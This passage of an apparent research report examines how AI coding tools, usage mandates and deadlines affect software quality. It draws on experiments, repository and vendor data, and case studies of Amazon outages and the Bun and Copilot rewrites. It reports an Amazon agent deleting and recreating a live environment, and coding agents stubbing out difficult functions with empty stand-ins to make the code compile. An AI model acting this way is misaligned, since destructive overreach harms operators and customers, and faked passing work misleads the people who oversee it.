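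The experiment ended in January 2025, and most of the AI users relied on tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. None of them handed the whole task to an agent. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) contrast the experiment's result with a study of code repositories in which problems in AI-written code persisted. They suggest that the effect on quality depends on the task and the setting. Workplace pressure may be part of that setting, but neither study measured it.

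In the first phase, AI users finished about 31% sooner than the others. Borg and colleagues had assigned people to use AI partly because those people already liked working that way, so this phase was not randomised. The AI group also included more beginners in Java, the programming language of the task. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that, at least by this estimate, AI users had produced their code faster, and the developers who later received it still had no detectable trouble with it.

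### Learning a new library with AI

An Anthropic experiment from January 2026 looked at what programmers learned from a coding task, whereas Borg and colleagues studied whether someone else could work with the code. Scientific American reports that software engineers had to solve a task with an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Those with AI were slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a quiz on the library afterward, they scored 17% lower than those without it.

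The gap was largest on questions about debugging. This matters because engineers most need to understand code when it fails. For example, an engineer might add discount codes to an online shop by having AI write the code that calls an unfamiliar payment library. The feature works, but the engineer never learns how the library handles refunds. If a refund fails weeks later, the engineer has to learn this while customers wait.

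Engineers who asked the AI questions generally did better in the quiz than those who just had it generate the code. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, so the result doesn't show that employers can solve the problem by telling people to ask more questions. A further trial could test this by randomly assigning people to ask for either explanations or finished code.

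The researchers worried that workplace pressure would push engineers to use AI just to finish as fast as possible. This concern is reasonable because asking for an explanation and reading it takes longer than accepting an answer. However, the experiment compared people who used AI with people who didn't, so it did not test the effect of pressure. The quiz also tested only what people knew shortly after one task, and the AI users might have caught up with more practice. The result is more credible because Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, has little to gain from publishing evidence that AI can hold back learning.

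A usage mandate could make this problem worse or better, depending on what it rewards. An engineer can meet a token quota by asking the AI to explain a library at length, and will probably learn something, but a quota for AI-written code gives no credit for understanding the code.

### What colleagues think of AI users

Engineers may avoid AI even when it works well, because using it can make them look less competent. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Those who read that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average than those who read that the author had not. The penalty was 13% for female authors and 6% for male authors.

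Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what reviewers believed about its author. A manager may therefore mark down an engineer under a usage mandate for using too little AI, while a colleague thinks less of the engineer for using it at all. The easiest way to satisfy both is to use AI enough to show up on the company's dashboard and not mention it in the pull request. This may partly explain why two in five developers told Adaptavist that they did not always fully disclose their AI use.

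Hidden AI use can harm quality, because reviewers who don't know that an agent wrote a change may assume its author has thought about every line, and so ask fewer questions than they should. Requiring authors to say how they used AI would help reviewers but also expose authors to the penalty, so an employer would have to make sure that nobody suffers for being honest.

Reviewers in the experiment judged a stranger from a single piece of code. Colleagues who work together every day have much better evidence of each other's ability, so the label "used AI" may count for less among them. The penalty may also have shrunk since 2025. Most professional developers now use coding agents every week, so using one reveals little about a person. Mandates might even reduce the stigma by giving everyone an obvious reason for using AI other than a lack of skill.

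### A trial of deadlines and job threats

None of these experiments randomly assigned engineers to different levels of deadline pressure or threat of job loss. Basten and colleagues varied how many deadlines were impossible, but their participants were students who did not use AI. Probst tested layoff threats in a laboratory, long before AI coding tools existed. The medical-device study comes closest to testing pressure at work, but it concerns pressure to use AI rather than to finish sooner.

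Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could hire professional engineers on short contracts and give them all the same coding agent and the same task, such as adding discount codes to an unfamiliar online shop. The request would not mention customers who enter two codes at once or return part of an order. The researchers would toss a coin to decide whether each engineer got four hours or eight. They would first test the task on other engineers to make sure that four hours was enough to build a working feature but not to check it thoroughly.

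A second coin toss would vary job insecurity. Half of the engineers would be guaranteed further paid work. The others would be told that only some of them would get it, with the fastest chosen first. The researchers would have to follow this rule for the threat to be honest. Losing a follow-on contract is much less serious than losing a permanent job, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of a real threat, but it would not put anyone's livelihood at risk. A larger version would add a third group, who would compete for the same work by leaving the fewest faults. Theory predicts that engineers who fear being slow will check less, while those who fear being blamed may check more.

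Several measures would be better than one, because pressure should do the most damage where managers can't see it:

- Hidden tests would show whether the code handles two discount codes and partial refunds.
- Screen recordings, which METR used in its first trial, would show how long each engineer spent reading the agent's code.
- An interview the next day, without AI, would show whether the engineer could explain the code.
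- A month later, other engineers would change the code, as in the experiment by Borg and colleagues.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two groups in a comparison needs about this many people:

n = 15.7/d²

The difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, is d. Detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5) takes about 63 people in each group, or 126 in total, which is close to the 128 that Borg and colleagues aimed for. Detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) takes about 390 in each group. Using two coin tosses doesn't double these numbers, because every engineer counts in both comparisons, once by deadline and once by job security. But finding out whether a threat to job security does extra harm when the deadline is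 also short would take far more people.

Hiring 128 engineers for eight hours each would cost about $154,000 at the $150 an hour that METR first paid, even if those with the short deadline received the same pay. That is little compared with what large companies spend on tokens. Recruiting should also be easier than for METR's second trial, since nobody would have to give up AI.

A trial on one task would still miss much of what happens in a company, where engineers maintain their own code and review one another's work for years. An employer could test pressure more realistically by changing its policy for some teams before others, in random order. The medical-device company came close to doing this by accident. A software company that plans to add review time to its schedules, for example, could start with 20 of its 40 teams, then compare change failure rates and the amount of rewritten code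 after six months. It should assign whole teams, not individuals, because an engineer with a relaxed deadline may review a colleague's rushed work.

An employer could test whether fear of losing their jobs affects engineers' work by promising randomly chosen teams that nobody would lose their job because of AI for a year. Threatening teams with dismissal instead would be irresponsible. If the teams given the promise then checked their code more carefully and raised more objections than the others, this would be good evidence that fear had made them less careful and less willing to object.

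## Code and delivery records from teams that adopted AI

Experiments last hours or weeks and study people who agreed to take part. Software teams also record their ordinary work in systems that store every code change and log reviews, releases and faults. These records can cover years and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the tools, but researchers still have to choose what to count.

### What the records count

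Static analysis tools read code without running it and warn about patterns that often cause trouble, such as an unused variable or a database query that an attacker could alter. The number of warnings usually grows with the amount of code. If an online shop's code grows from 10,000 lines with 100 warnings to 14,000 lines with 130, warnings have risen by 30% but fallen slightly per line. Some warnings are false alarms, and code with no warnings can still be wrong, for example by refunding customers the wrong amount.

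Complexity scores estimate how hard code is to follow, for example by adding points for conditions nested inside other conditions. They also grow with the amount of code, and careful work can raise them. A feature that handles two discount codes and a partial refund needs more conditions than one that ignores those cases, so it may get a worse score even though it is the better version.

Code churn is code that engineers rewrite or delete, often soon after merging it into the shared code. High churn can mean that the first attempt was poor or that a team is clearing out old code. Telling these apart requires knowing how old the deleted lines were.

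Review time usually includes waiting. If a pull request is opened on Monday and a colleague approves it on Wednesday after reading it for ten minutes, its review time is two days. A shorter review time may mean that pull requests have become clearer or that reviewers have started skimming.

The change failure rate depends partly on how a team groups its changes. If one change in ten is faulty, the rate is 10% when the team releases them separately and 100% when it releases them together, although customers get the same fault. Incidents are faults serious enough for a team to log. Better monitoring will raise the incident count, and engineers who fear blame may lower it by not reporting faults.

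### Problems in AI-written code on GitHub

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 commits (recorded changes to code) in 6,299 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They identified AI's work by the traces tools leave in a project's history, such as an agent's account name or a line naming Claude as co-author. They checked 100 of these commits by hand and confirmed 99; the other was no longer available. The study covers only openly labelled use of five tools (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin), so it misses code that a developer pasted from a chat window.

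The researchers ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit. They counted a problem as new only if it appeared on a line the commit changed. They found 484,366 new problems, of which 89.3% were "code smells", patterns that make working code harder to maintain. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security weaknesses. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

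About 9% of the commits introduced problems. Those commits introduced an average of 17.5 problems each and were probably large. In one commit to Firecrawl, a popular project, the agent Devin added a call that used an undefined variable. That part of the program would crash whenever it ran, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests that engineers tend to remove such problems early or leave them alone, since a smaller share of the older problems should remain if engineers were steadily fixing them. However, the older commits came from different projects and earlier tools.

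The true share of problems that persisted may be higher. Liu and colleagues counted a problem as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the whole file, even if nobody had noticed the problem. The accuracy figures for their hand-checked sample also imply that about half of those 99 problems were still present. The overall share might be so much lower because a few huge commits had problems that all disappeared together.

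Liu and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison, so these numbers can't be used to conclude that AI writes worse code than people do. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security weaknesses as they removed. A fair comparison with people would be difficult because commits without a label may also contain AI code, and agents may be given different work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects used agents most often for documentation, testing and managing dependencies, the outside code that a project relies on.

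### Projects before and after adoption

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University avoided the problem of labelling each change by comparing whole projects. They searched GitHub for Cursor's settings files and found 806 projects that had adopted the editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted it but used the same programming language and had similar activity levels and growth rates. They then estimated Cursor's effect using difference-in-differences, the method from the study of AI query quotas.

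In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor made 55% more commits than expected and added several times as many lines of code. The speed gain disappeared after two months, but warnings and code complexity stayed higher. In a second analysis, growth in code volume accounted for most of the extra warnings, and Cursor had no detectable effect of its own on them. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects that grew the same way without Cursor.

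*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the comparison for coding agents, which projects had mostly adopted in the spring and summer of 2025. It separated 401 projects with no visible sign of earlier AI use from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. In the table, an asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
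|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated code | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

The rise in complexity is the most consistent result, but the evidence that agents caused it is weaker for projects that already had an AI editor. Code in those projects was already unusually complex two months before the first pull request from an agent, and Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning. Something else, such as a major new feature, may have made the code more complex and also led the team to try an agent. The two studies share three researchers and largely the same methods, so the second is a useful repeat but not a fully independent check.

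Volunteers can also stop using a tool that annoys them, and He and colleagues think many did after their initial excitement turned to frustration. They estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out the gain in speed, far more than it rose. They also found a gain in speed in months when a project was still adjusting its Cursor settings.

A company with a usage mandate might keep people using the tool despite that frustration. This could preserve the gain in speed or produce more code that nobody wanted to write that way. Companies may also catch more problems through compulsory reviews and tests. A mandate could therefore do more or less harm than the open-source figures would imply, so they are a poor guide to its effects.

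### Records from inside companies

Most large collections of company records belong to firms that sell tools for measuring engineering work, which benefit when managers believe that AI has made measurement more necessary. One of these firms, Faros, analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (Faros, 2026) compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

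The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, to more than five times its earlier level, and the average rose by 199.6%. These times come mostly from task-tracking systems, where a job can be marked "in review" while nobody is reading it. The median wait before anyone started a review also rose, by 156.6%. The figures are good evidence that work was piling up at review, but they don't measure how carefully reviewers read.

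Faros also found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. The report does not make clear whether this is a rise in their number or their share. If it is the number, part of the increase comes from each developer merging 16% more pull requests, and the unreviewed share rose by about 13%.

The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with Faros's other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. If the number of developers stayed the same while each merged 16% more pull requests, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. Faros may have drawn the figures from different companies, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents may have had very large percentage increases. Its figures for bugs are more consistent. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, which implies about 33% more bugs per pull request, and Faros reports 28.7%. A rise of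 about 30% is a more believable estimate of the change in quality than a rise of 242.7%.

Even that rise may not be due to AI. AI use grew throughout the period, so a team's quarters of highest use are usually its latest. If the team's company also laid off testers, shortened deadlines or started logging faults more thoroughly, Faros's method would attribute the results to AI. Faros also published only measures that had a statistically significant link with AI use, which leaves out anything that stayed the same.

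Faros's figure for churn has the same weakness. The ratio of deleted to added lines rose by 861%. With that increase, a team that used to delete 10 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 96. Faros suggests that engineers may have been replacing poor AI code, clearing out old systems, or returning sooner to improve work they had never liked. It says it cannot tell from its data which explanation is right.

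Other records are more mixed. *Acceleration Whiplash*, Velosa's blog post about the Faros report, cites a year-long study of 300 engineers at a technology company in which review time fell by 31.8%. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* describes 28 million automated runs at CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team sent 7% less work to its main body of code. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. A failed build wastes time, but it can also mean a test caught a fault before it reached customers.

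DX, another company that sells engineering measurement, found that firms differed widely. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* (2026) reports a talk by Laura Tacho, DX's chief technology officer, about data on 67,000 developers from November 2025 to February 2026. Some companies had twice as many customer-facing incidents, while others had half as many. The article does not give the number of companies in each group or their sizes. At a small firm, doubling could mean going from three incidents in a quarter to six, which could easily be chance.

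DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Justin Reock, DX's deputy chief technology officer, reports in it that change failure rates rose or fell by up to about three percentage points. From DX's industry benchmark of 4%, a three-point change would mean 75% more or 75% fewer failed releases. Reock said in DX's podcast *AI in engineering* (2026) that companies had always differed in this way but that the swings had become larger.

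The average across these companies could therefore barely change even if some had far more failures and others far fewer. DORA's surveys found a modest link between AI adoption and unstable software, which is consistent with this spread. DX can no longer compare AI users with non-users, because it has almost no non-users left. DX also found that teams were releasing more often, whereas Faros found 11% fewer releases, though only a tenth of its data included releases.

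### Tests, small changes and review capacity

Tacho explains the split by saying that AI helps well-organised companies and exposes the faults of struggling ones. DORA takes a similar view and names seven practices, including a clear AI policy, that it says increase the benefits of AI. But Faros reports that companies with strong engineering practices before AI suffered the same decline as the rest, though its main findings don't give separate figures for the two groups. DORA relies on surveys, and the published accounts of DX's talk don't explain how DX decided which companies were well organised. If DX looked at their results first, the explanation would be circular.

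Automated tests are the most plausible protection, because they run at the same speed however much code an agent produces. A manager in a hurry also can't skip them without changing the rules. *AI Impact Report* (Reock, 2026), which covers the first quarter, called them "no longer optional". But DX's published results do not compare failure rates at companies with good and poor tests. Such a comparison would need care, because a company with few faults has more time to write tests.

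Small changes are easier to review and reverse. DX found that the average pull request grew from 42 lines to 72. Reock suggested slow builds as one reason, since an engineer with five features ready and a 45-minute wait for each build may put all five into one pull request to wait only once. Faster builds might therefore do more than a size limit to keep changes small.

Neither company has shown that larger pull requests explain the extra faults. Brian Houck, a DX researcher, said on the same podcast that he had studied how pull request size affects review but not how it relates to failed releases. Faros plans to check in a later report whether bugs and incidents still rise after controlling for size. Both companies' advice to keep changes small is sensible, but it is based more on older engineering experience than on these records.

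Review capacity matters most where tests can't catch the problem, for example when a change runs correctly but makes the system harder to extend. The growing review queues that Faros reports are consistent with a shortage of capacity. More reviewers would help only if they had time to understand the code. Faros argues that companies should instead improve the code before it reaches review. Faros has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for guiding AI agents, but the conclusion could still be right.

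Houck expects that some of the differences between firms would follow a pattern if DX accounted for their industry, programming languages and the age of their code. A young company may do well with AI because it has a small, modern codebase, which an old bank could not copy. Until someone makes those adjustments, the case for tests, small changes and review capacity depends mostly on knowing how each one catches faults.

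### Supervision without reading every line

If a team cannot read everything an agent writes, it needs other ways to keep control. Stolze and Strässle interviewed five practitioners about what they did instead. They describe these practices as "layered supervision", with three kinds of control that make up for one another's gaps.

The first layer guides the agent before it writes anything. Engineers describe the task in detail, plan the design, and put the team's conventions into files that the agent reads. One software architect estimated that he spent two-thirds of his time refining these specifications. An agent will usually carry out a vague request that an experienced colleague might question.

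The second layer is automatic checks, including tests and linting, a kind of static analysis that enforces coding rules. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the team writes a rule that makes the build fail whenever the mistake appears. For the online shop, a rule could stop any code outside the pricing module from changing a price. The agent may ignore a written instruction not to do this, but it can't merge code that fails the build.

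People then concentrate on what the rules cannot check, such as whether the design makes sense and will be easy to change. Some watch the agent work and interrupt when it goes off course. One participant, a senior engineer at a digital agency, did not expect to understand every line but wanted to be able to use logs and diagrams to reconstruct how the system worked when something went wrong. The architect thought the level of understanding needed depended on the stakes. It may be fine if nobody understands the code of a short-lived prototype, but someone should understand every statement in a change that moves a company's database.

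This approach removes much of the work of review but moves some of it into planning, which teams may also rush to meet a deadline. One engineering manager described a project in which AI-written changes had built up for months without enough people to review them. The team eventually rewrote a substantial feature from scratch. He thought they might have noticed the problem sooner without AI, because they would have produced less code.

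The evidence that layered supervision works is thin. Stolze and Strässle relied on five people's accounts of their own work and did not measure how many faults got through. Strässle was one of the five, although he became a co-author only after Stolze had finished sorting the interviews into themes. The architect warned that his methods suited a modern, consistent codebase and would probably not transfer to an old one. In a related survey of 50 computer science graduates, only 13 used instruction files for their AI tools, and 23 wanted help with standards for reviewing AI code.

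### Separating adoption from pressure

These records don't show why people used AI. A project's Cursor settings file looks the same whether the team was eager to try the tool or a manager insisted on it. High use doesn't mean that engineers were required to use AI, either. According to DX, the job-search company Indeed raised AI adoption from 25% to 97% with training and a suggested target for completing it, but never required engineers to use the tools.

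Some of the developers in Faros's data were probably under pressure to use AI. The share of developers with a licence stayed flat while use rose, and Faros says companies spent the year pushing staff who had access but weren't using it regularly. But the report does not separate teams that were encouraged from those that faced penalties, or either group from teams with new deadlines. Rewards can also distort the records. Reock acknowledged that DX does not know how many companies had given engineers an incentive to raise the number of pull requests, one of DX's main measures of speed.

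Researchers could learn much more by linking code and delivery records to the dates and terms of each employer's demands. For a usage mandate, they would also need to know how much each engineer used AI before the rule began. Engineers who already used an agent most days probably needed no pushing, while those who started the week the rule took effect probably did. If the new users' code needed more repairs, inexperience could be part of the reason. Researchers could account for that by comparing them with engineers who had started voluntarily and had used the tools for the same length of time.

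To study delivery pressure, researchers would need the time managers allowed for each piece of work, the engineers' own estimates, and changes in team size. They could then use difference-in-differences to compare the change failure rates of teams whose deadlines became shorter with those of teams that kept their deadlines and used the same agent just as heavily. With the dates of layoff announcements, they could make a similar comparison for job insecurity, especially if they also used short surveys to ask engineers how safe they felt.

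Much of this information already exists. Faros draws on task, incident and staffing systems, and DX combines delivery records with surveys of developers. Employers know when they set a target or cut a schedule. They would have to let outside researchers publish the results for groups of teams and keep individual scores away from managers. If managers could see those scores, engineers would have the same reason to manipulate the new records as they had to inflate their token counts.

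## Outages and rewrites at individual companies

Records from thousands of teams rarely show why a particular change went wrong. Examining a single outage or project sometimes shows whether anyone faced a usage mandate or a deadline, who checked the change, whether the same fault could have happened without AI, and what the company did afterwards. Amazon's outages are the most disputed case. Two very large rewrites from 2026 are the best-known examples of fast AI-driven work that seems to have held up.

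### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, lost access for 13 hours to a tool for tracking their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the whole setup in which the service ran.

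*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that employees told the newspaper AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers operating them. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for the change, but did not in this case.

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. By default, Kiro asks for permission before acting, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

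Both explanations can be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent initiated it. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but most would probably have hesitated before removing a live service. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) holds the engineer responsible for failing to restrict the agent, and adds that agents can cause damage in ways developers do not expect. Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it considered the missing second check important.

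Amazon was encouraging its engineers to use AI, and Orosz argues that such incentives naturally lead to overuse. But nobody has reported that these engineers used Kiro to meet a target, or that they were short of time.

The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, but the public accounts contain too little detail to support any conclusions about it.

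### Amazon's shop, March 2026

Amazon's online shop had several serious outages within a week in March 2026, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. During the longest, which lasted nearly six hours, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon attributed this outage to a release of new code.

Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice-president who later explained the closure of Kirorank, asked engineers to attend a normally optional meeting about the outages. His briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of AI without fully established safeguards among the factors. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change, according to the newspaper's *Amazon holds engineering meeting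 following AI-related outages*.

Amazon disputed much of this. It said none of the outages discussed at the meeting involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims and that reports of new approval requirements were false.

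The note and Amazon's reply are partly about different things. The note described a trend over months, while Amazon counted the outages of one week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, as when an engineer acts on an AI tool's advice. Amazon went further and said the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread too widely. That is hard to accept, since bad advice from an AI tool led to the error. Without the tool, the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the same wiki page, but might also have noticed that the page was old.

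The two accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. Treadwell may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or a practice that some teams already followed. In TechRadar's headline, *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*, the rule also covers senior engineers, which does not match the Financial Times's description. It is therefore uncertain whether Amazon ever introduced the rule.

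Such a rule would take a lot of senior engineers' time. Someone who approved 30 changes a week and spent half an hour on each would spend 15 hours a week on approvals. PC Gamer objected in *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* that this would add to the workload of a much smaller workforce, because Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. The layoffs may also have caused the outages, because a team that loses experienced people has fewer who know how its systems fail. But none of these accounts shows that the teams responsible for the faulty systems had lost staff.

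### Anthropic's website and other complaints

In March 2026 Orosz complained publicly that Claude's website kept losing the beginning of his prompts. The page showed its text box before his subscription details had loaded. When they loaded about a second later, the page reset the box and deleted what he had typed. This happened on every visit, and Orosz believed it affected every paying customer. A product manager confirmed that Anthropic would fix the bug, and it was gone three days later.

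Claude Code generates about 80% of Anthropic's code, so Orosz assumed it had written much of the website too. He did not establish who or what had written the faulty part. Programmers made mistakes with the order in which parts of a page load long before AI coding tools existed. More worryingly, nobody at Anthropic seems to have caught such an obvious bug. A tester could have found it by typing as soon as the page appeared.

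Orosz thinks that Anthropic puts speed ahead of quality and that this makes business sense. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, a product for office work, in 10 days, while Microsoft took two to three months to launch a rival. Anthropic could fix flaws after the launch and still be ahead. If Orosz is right, Anthropic's engineers may have been under pressure to deliver quickly, but he quotes none of them describing a deadline.

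Some software executives have criticised how their own teams use agents. Dax Raad, who runs the company behind the coding agent OpenCode, warned his staff that agents were lowering the standard of what the team shipped and discouraging people from tidying up old code, without making the team faster. The chief technology officer of Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, said that AI makes projects easier to start but produces bloated code that slows them down later. Both were speaking generally, and neither traced a particular fault to pressure to use AI.

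The article's best evidence of pressure comes from an engineering manager at Meta, who told Orosz that managers see each engineer's token use when they compare performance. Low token use does no harm by itself, but an engineer who also seems to have achieved little now looks like an obvious low performer. At Uber, the heaviest AI users opened 52% more pull requests than other engineers, but the company's analysis did not cover the quality of their code. These are good reasons to expect careless work, but Orosz does not link them to a specific fault at either company.

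### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a year, before AI could have helped him. He used Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the young Sumner moved fast, "leading to mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Kelley is not a neutral source, since Bun abandoned his language, but engineers could clearly produce hurried code with serious faults before they had AI agents.

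In May 2026 Sumner had AI translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that catches many memory errors before a program can run. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, and Sumner set aside a week to test whether Anthropic's unreleased Fable 5 model could do the translation, though he did not expect it to work. His account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), mentions no mandate or outside deadline.

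Sumner first spent three hours planning the translation with the AI, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He then changed the instructions for the whole process so that other agents would reject such workarounds.

At least two AI reviewers looked for ways each change might be wrong, without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Sumner checked their work and read a lot of the code himself, but he could not have read it all. Reading the million added lines at 500 lines an hour would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

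He relied instead on Bun's existing tests, about 60,000 of them, which made more than a million checks. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions of Bun. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on every supported operating system and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

The 11 days ended with that merge. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, more than three months later. In between, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review, tested parts of the program with random input, and let users try a preview. Claude Code switched to the new version in June.

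By early July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust removed a line from the finished program because it was inside a check meant only for testing. A human translator could easily have made the same mistake. In another case, an agent had left in a placeholder number, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. The AI reviewers and the million checks had missed both faults.

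Users outside Anthropic also found improvements. Prisma, which makes database software, ran a program that had exposed a memory leak in old Bun. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new version's peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Bun's developers patched 36 security problems in the week of the merge, according to *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). It is unclear how many of these predated the rewrite.

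### Replacing GitHub's Copilot software in stages

GitHub's rewrite was more gradual and took about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, a senior engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, used agents to move the software that runs Copilot's agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. This took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so it could find faults in a new component while the rest of the old software was still in place.

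Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connected it to other software, although GitHub advertised the migration as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". He also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. The code went in through 128 pull requests that averaged about 6,250 new lines each, far more than a reviewer can read carefully. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that the existing tests of the whole system ran against the new code throughout.

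None of these accounts mentions a deadline or a usage target for the project, although Microsoft had told managers to consider AI use in performance reviews. Neither Engineer's Codex nor Downie reports how many faults users found later. The continued releases suggest that the software kept working, but the evidence that its quality was maintained is weaker than for Bun.

### Checking new code against an old program

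| Case | Known pressure | Main check on the change | What exposed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS cost tool | Company push to use AI | No second approval | The outage |
| Amazon shop, AI advice | Company push to use AI | Unknown | The outage |
| Anthropic website | Fast launches, no known deadline | Unknown | A customer's complaint |
| Bun rewrite | None reported | Existing tests, AI reviewers and some human reading | Tests, then early users |
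| Copilot rewrite | None reported for the project | Existing tests and colleagues' review | Tests; later faults unknown |

Both rewrites began with a program that already worked. Engineer's Codex argues that such a program acts as a specification, because an agent can compare its work with what the old version does. For example, if an online shop moves to a new programming language, engineers can run the same 10,000 past orders through the old and new versions and investigate every price that differs. Because the computer does most of the checking, engineers have little reason to skip it when a deadline is tight.

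The rewrites are a poor basis for setting deadlines for most new product work, which has no earlier version to test against. A new discount feature, for example, has no old prices to match, so someone has to decide how it should treat refunds before a test can check them. If an agent writes its own tests, they may repeat the mistakes in its code.

A rewrite can miss behavior in the old program that nobody tested or wrote down. Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that such a project needs extremely thorough tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Sumner and Toub also seem to have been free to decide how to work, and Sumner could merge his code without promising an immediate release. An engineer with the same agents and a fixed launch date might have had to release the code to everyone with the 19 faults still in it.

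In the AWS outage, an agent deleted a live environment. Tighter permissions or a second approval would have been more useful than code tests, which would not have prevented the outage. Engineers can still do good work under a usage mandate. Shopify, which made AI use a basic expectation, rebuilt its Shop app in 12 weeks with a core team of six engineers and reported better stability, according to Engineer's Codex.

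These cases are not typical of ordinary work. Journalists report a six-hour outage at Amazon but not the thousands of AI-assisted changes that cause no trouble, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many of those there were. GitHub and Anthropic sell coding agents, so they have good reason to publicise impressive rewrites. If Sumner's week-long test had failed, he could have deleted the code and probably would not have written about it. Data from hundreds of companies are a better guide to how often such work goes wrong. Some of those companies had more failures after adopting AI, and others had fewer.

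## Employment data and engineers' job security

For engineers in the United States, the difficulty of finding a new job has grown more since 2022 than the risk of losing one. Companies are not losing or dismissing staff faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they advertise far fewer software jobs than at the 2022 peak and hire fewer beginners.

### Employment and vacancies in 2026

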